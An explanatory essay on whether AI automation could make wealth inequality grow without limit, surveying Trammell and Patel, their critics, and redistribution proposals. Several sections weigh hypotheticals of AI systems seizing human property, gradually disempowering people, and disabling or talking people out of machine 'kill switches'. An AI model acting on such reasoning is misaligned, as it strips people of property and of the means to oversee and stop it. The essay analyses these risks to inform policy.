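In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could make inequality between people grow without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that the rich pull ever further ahead, because they save more and earn higher returns, unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution stop them. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

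The difference depends on how easily capital can replace labour (the elasticity of substitution). Suppose pay rises 10% relative to the cost of machines, and companies respond by using more machines per worker:

| Increase in machines per worker | Elasticity | Spending on machines relative to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Falls by about 5% |
| 10% | 1 | Stays the same |
| 20% | 2 | Rises by about 9% |

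When the elasticity is below 1, the rich can't increase capital's share of income by accumulating more of it. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so extra hammers lower the return on hammers and raise the pay of people who can use them. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few families own the oases. If the families all keep digging new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that their combined income drops.

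Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Robots that could do every job would change this, because extra robots wouldn't need extra workers. Owners could then keep accumulating robots without driving down their returns by much, and income would go to people roughly in proportion to the capital they owned.

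Capital is distributed much more unequally than pay. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Many people's main asset is a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little value from automation because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. They also think that the fastest-growing companies will often be private, and that only large investors can buy stakes in them. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

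Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person gets all of it. The highest recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return.

If the rich save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns, the wealth gap keeps growing. Suppose one family has $100 million, earns 20% a year and reinvests four fifths of that, so its wealth grows 16% a year. Another has $100,000, earns 15% and reinvests half, so its wealth grows 7.5%. After 30 years the second family is nearly nine times as rich as before, but the first is about 9,800 times as rich as the second, up from 1,000 times. Today a talented child of the second family might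 catch up by founding a company, but once AI systems are the best entrepreneurs, the returns go to whoever owns those systems.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing equipment and know-how that made their workers more productive, but this would no longer help much if workers weren't needed. Natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so owning oil or minerals would make up for the loss in only a few countries.

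### Would capital's share keep rising?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that share will reach 100%. Investors add machines only if the return covers the value the machines lose each year plus the reward savers want for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better versions replace it. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, investors stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

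This is a reasonable objection to the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but it doesn't remove much of the inequality. If owners received 80% of all income, people without shares would still have to compete for part of the remaining 20%. Rapid obsolescence is also weaker protection than it seems, because when a chip loses value to a successor that does more work for the same price, investors can spend the same amount each year and still get more machine work that competes with people's.

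Albrecht's second objection is that the remedy Trammell and Patel want, a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes, would lower wages. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. If returns are taxed at 20%, machines have to earn 5% before tax, so investors build fewer of them until returns rise to that level. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less.

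That matters a great deal while most people live on wages, but much less once they earn hardly any. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* (2026) that if the economy becomes enormously rich, even a very small tax could support everyone. Trammell and Patel concede that a tax on capital would slow growth, but they see no other way to limit wealth inequality.

They worry more that owners would move their capital abroad. If capital earns 5% a year and an investor puts all new investment into the lower-tax of two countries, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so even an empty country could attract them.

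Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he thinks they overlook the least plausible of those assumptions. They assume that people rather than AI systems will keep owning capital, that people will still control their investments when AI systems are far more capable, and that everyone will respect property rights at any scale. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

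Mowshowitz is also less troubled by losing relative position. He would happily accept 1,000 times what he has now, and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality, because the very rich can turn their wealth into political power.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people could lose their share even if they began with all the capital and nobody broke the law. His precedent is the landowning aristocracy, a small class that owned most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force.

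Millidge thinks owners of today's capital would face the same problems landowners faced during industrialization. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, earned far more than farmland. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that used their own profits to expand and needed few outside investors. Landowners also couldn't charge an industrialist the full value of a site, because the industrialist knew much better than they did what a factory there would earn.

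Some of the new wealth therefore always goes to newcomers, and Millidge argues that even a 1% loss to AI systems in each round of growth would eventually dilute the human share. How fast this happens depends on the size of the loss. If people keep 99% of their share in each round, it takes 69 rounds to fall to half, but if they keep only 50%, it falls below 1% in seven. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, but most of the rest goes to other people, such as the founders of new companies.

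British history suggests the decline can take a long time. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, but the historian W. D. Rubinstein estimated that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880. Farmland then lost value, largely because railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws, and by 1919 the government was taxing the largest estates at 40% when their owners died. Some landowners did very well out of industrialization, particularly those with coal under their land or fields on the edge of a growing city. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive districts.

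A reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that other people gained on the aristocracy because they could earn money from their work and keep it, whereas AI systems that receive no wages have nothing to save. This difference matters more than the dates. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, they would have to compete with copies of themselves, which could push their pay down to the cost of running them, as happens to the emulated workers in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. They would then own almost nothing even though they did nearly all the work.

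The history of the aristocracy is therefore better evidence about which people will own the new capital than about whether people will own it at all. Founders and early investors in AI companies are in the position of the industrialists, while someone whose savings are in a house is closer to a landowner who had only farmland.

Millidge's final point is that investors could lose control of a company long before they lost ownership, because they might be unable to follow what AI systems did with it. This could happen even if the AI systems had no wealth.

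Millidge and Barnett distinguish these losses from a fall in living standards. Many former aristocratic families have better medicine, travel and homes than their ancestors did, but far less power. Barnett sees nothing wrong in principle with humanity declining peacefully in this way. Millidge would prevent it by keeping AI agents from acting, trading and copying themselves independently of people.

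### Would AI systems respect human property?

People's ownership also depends on AI systems obeying the law when they could break it. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree with no skills to sell needs the locals to respect property, but doesn't need to share their values. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as with one another.

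In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Grace explains how law might protect the weak even if the strong don't care about them. Anyone who wants to rob a weaker group must first recruit a majority, and risks punishment if the plan gets out. Those who join also set a precedent that someone could later use against them.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 American states could easily defeat it in a war or change the constitution to take everything its people own. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would then trust property rights anywhere, and the economy would collapse. (Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, according to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).)

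This deterrent is stronger when people own little. If AI systems own everything that people don't, and seizing human property destroys some of the world's wealth through lost trust, then:

AI systems gain from a seizure if the fraction of wealth destroyed < people's share of wealth

If people own 1% of all wealth, a seizure that destroys more than 1% of it leaves AI systems worse off, but if people own 95%, AI systems gain even from a seizure that destroys 90%. This calculation leaves out the chance that the seizure fails, which may protect people better while they are still strong. But it suggests that mutual self-interest could protect a modest human income much better than a dominant human share. Hanson similarly expects people to have a comfortable but not central place in such a world.

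The argument also works only if AI systems have property to lose. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett imagines an AI system that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. If it can earn money and buy paperclips, it has good reason not to steal, because it could be caught and shut down. It has much less to lose if it can't own anything. Salib and Goldstein's game-theory models suggest that under current law, people and AI systems would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other.

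Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems could respect one another's property but not ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer would steal from a neighbour. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new system that they all trust, and people couldn't take part in such arrangements on equal terms. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey the mice. Few would expect those laws to last, even though nobody could say when they would fail.

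Assadi doubts that AI systems could trust one another so easily. Neural networks are hard to interpret even from the inside, and one party could hide a weakness in a jointly built system. Much more sophisticated parties have also let weaker ones keep some of their property. Amazon doesn't rob people who sell ice cream on the beach, and some Indian royal families kept their lands under British rule.

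The ice cream seller is weak evidence, because the seller and Amazon share the same courts and police, which are run by people. Assadi cites Tasmania as a worse precedent. British colonists killed many of the inhabitants in the 19th century, removed the rest and took all the land. Assadi thinks people would be safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined organisations that also included people than if they suddenly faced a powerful and separate society of AI systems.

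Grace similarly warns against a sharp legal line between people and AI systems, because a majority could agree to rob everyone on one side of it without fearing that they would be next. A ban on AI property keeps people's share of wealth at 100% on paper, but it draws such a line and gives AI systems no stake in the law. If AI systems can own property, they have more reason to defend property rights, but people's share can then shrink year after year without anyone breaking the law.

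### When governments and companies no longer need people

People could also lose their property, or the benefits they live on, through decisions made by human institutions. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI systems do the work, states and companies will no longer need most people and so will have less reason to look after them. Drago compares this to the resource curse. A government funded by oil instead of taxes depends little on whether its citizens are healthy and well educated, and oil-dependent countries often do less to raise ordinary people's living standards than countries with more varied economies.

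The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has used the money to pay for public services. Rich countries also support older and disabled people whose work employers don't value highly. But the people who pay for and run those services are still mostly workers with votes, so these examples don't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

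Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power without being useful workers. Power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from producing them, and they think a society could deliberately maintain enough of this power to give everyone a say. They compare maintaining it to going to the gym, which people started doing when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), finds this unconvincing. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as institutions stop depending on them. In a reply to Trammell and Patel, Kulveit argues that people control states for several reasons besides their economic value. Officials, soldiers and police officers are human, citizens can revolt, and there are elections. AI could weaken most of these at about the same time as it replaces workers.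 Threats of violence would also work badly, because a biological weapon would harm people far more than a government that ran on computers. If such threats did work, the government would have a reason to control its population more tightly.

Kulveit's argument is strongest for a government that has replaced its officials and soldiers with AI systems. Until then, people can still vote to keep human judges, police officers and soldiers, or to give every citizen a share of the new capital. People have more power to demand such measures while employers still need their work, which is a reason to act before wages fall.

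### Which kinds of redistribution preserve a share?

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital, from least to most. Each could provide an income, but none automatically preserves people's share of total income.

| Proposal | Who controls the capital | What would keep recipients' share from falling |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Gifts that grow as fast as total income |
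| Universal basic income | Private owners, within laws that voters can influence | Payments set as a fixed percentage of total income |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | A fund that grows as fast as private wealth |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Citizens who reinvest as much as other owners |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen, who can also switch machines off | The same |

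A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Suppose it is $20,000 a year in a country where the average income is $100,000, or 20% of all income. If the economy grows 30% a year and the payment rises only with prices, its share falls to about 1.5% in ten years, although recipients can buy as much as before. If the law instead fixes the payment at 20% of total income, it rises to about $276,000 at today's prices over the same period. The share is then safe as long as the government keeps paying, but recipients own nothing to fall back on if it stops.

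With universal basic capital, the government gives people shares in companies, so they receive dividends and can vote at shareholder meetings. They could keep collecting dividends even if a company moved abroad, and they wouldn't need a new political decision every year. But their share of wealth can still shrink. Suppose citizens receive 30% of all capital and spend everything it earns, while the other owners reinvest enough for their wealth to grow 5% a year. After 60 years the citizens' income is still the same, but their share of capital has fallen to about 2%. To keep 30%, they would have to reinvest as much as the richest owners do, or the government would have to keep giving them more shares.

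A sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned pool of investments, could reinvest on citizens' behalf. It could also buy stakes in private companies that small investors can't reach. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services. But citizens would depend on whoever ran the fund, and they would lose their protection if they lost control of the state.

Trammell and Ho explain why a government might give people capital even though they could buy shares with a basic income. Many people would save too little, especially if they were used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics.

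Kill switches would give each citizen the power to shut down particular machines. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that badly designed devices for destroying important equipment would be very dangerous. Unlike dividends, though, the switches would give people bargaining power. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, output fell by only 0.5% when half the population stopped working, so a strike would achieve almost nothing. If half the population could switch off half the machines, they would regain the bargaining power that workers have today. People would need to protect the switches from hackers, and from AI systems that could disable them or persuade people to give them up.

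All these proposals divide wealth among people. If AI systems could own property, governments would also have to tax the AI systems' wealth to protect humanity's share. Mowshowitz points out that some taxes economists have suggested, such as those on healthcare or desirable homes, would fall only on people. These taxes could make people more equal while leaving AI systems free to reinvest everything they earned.
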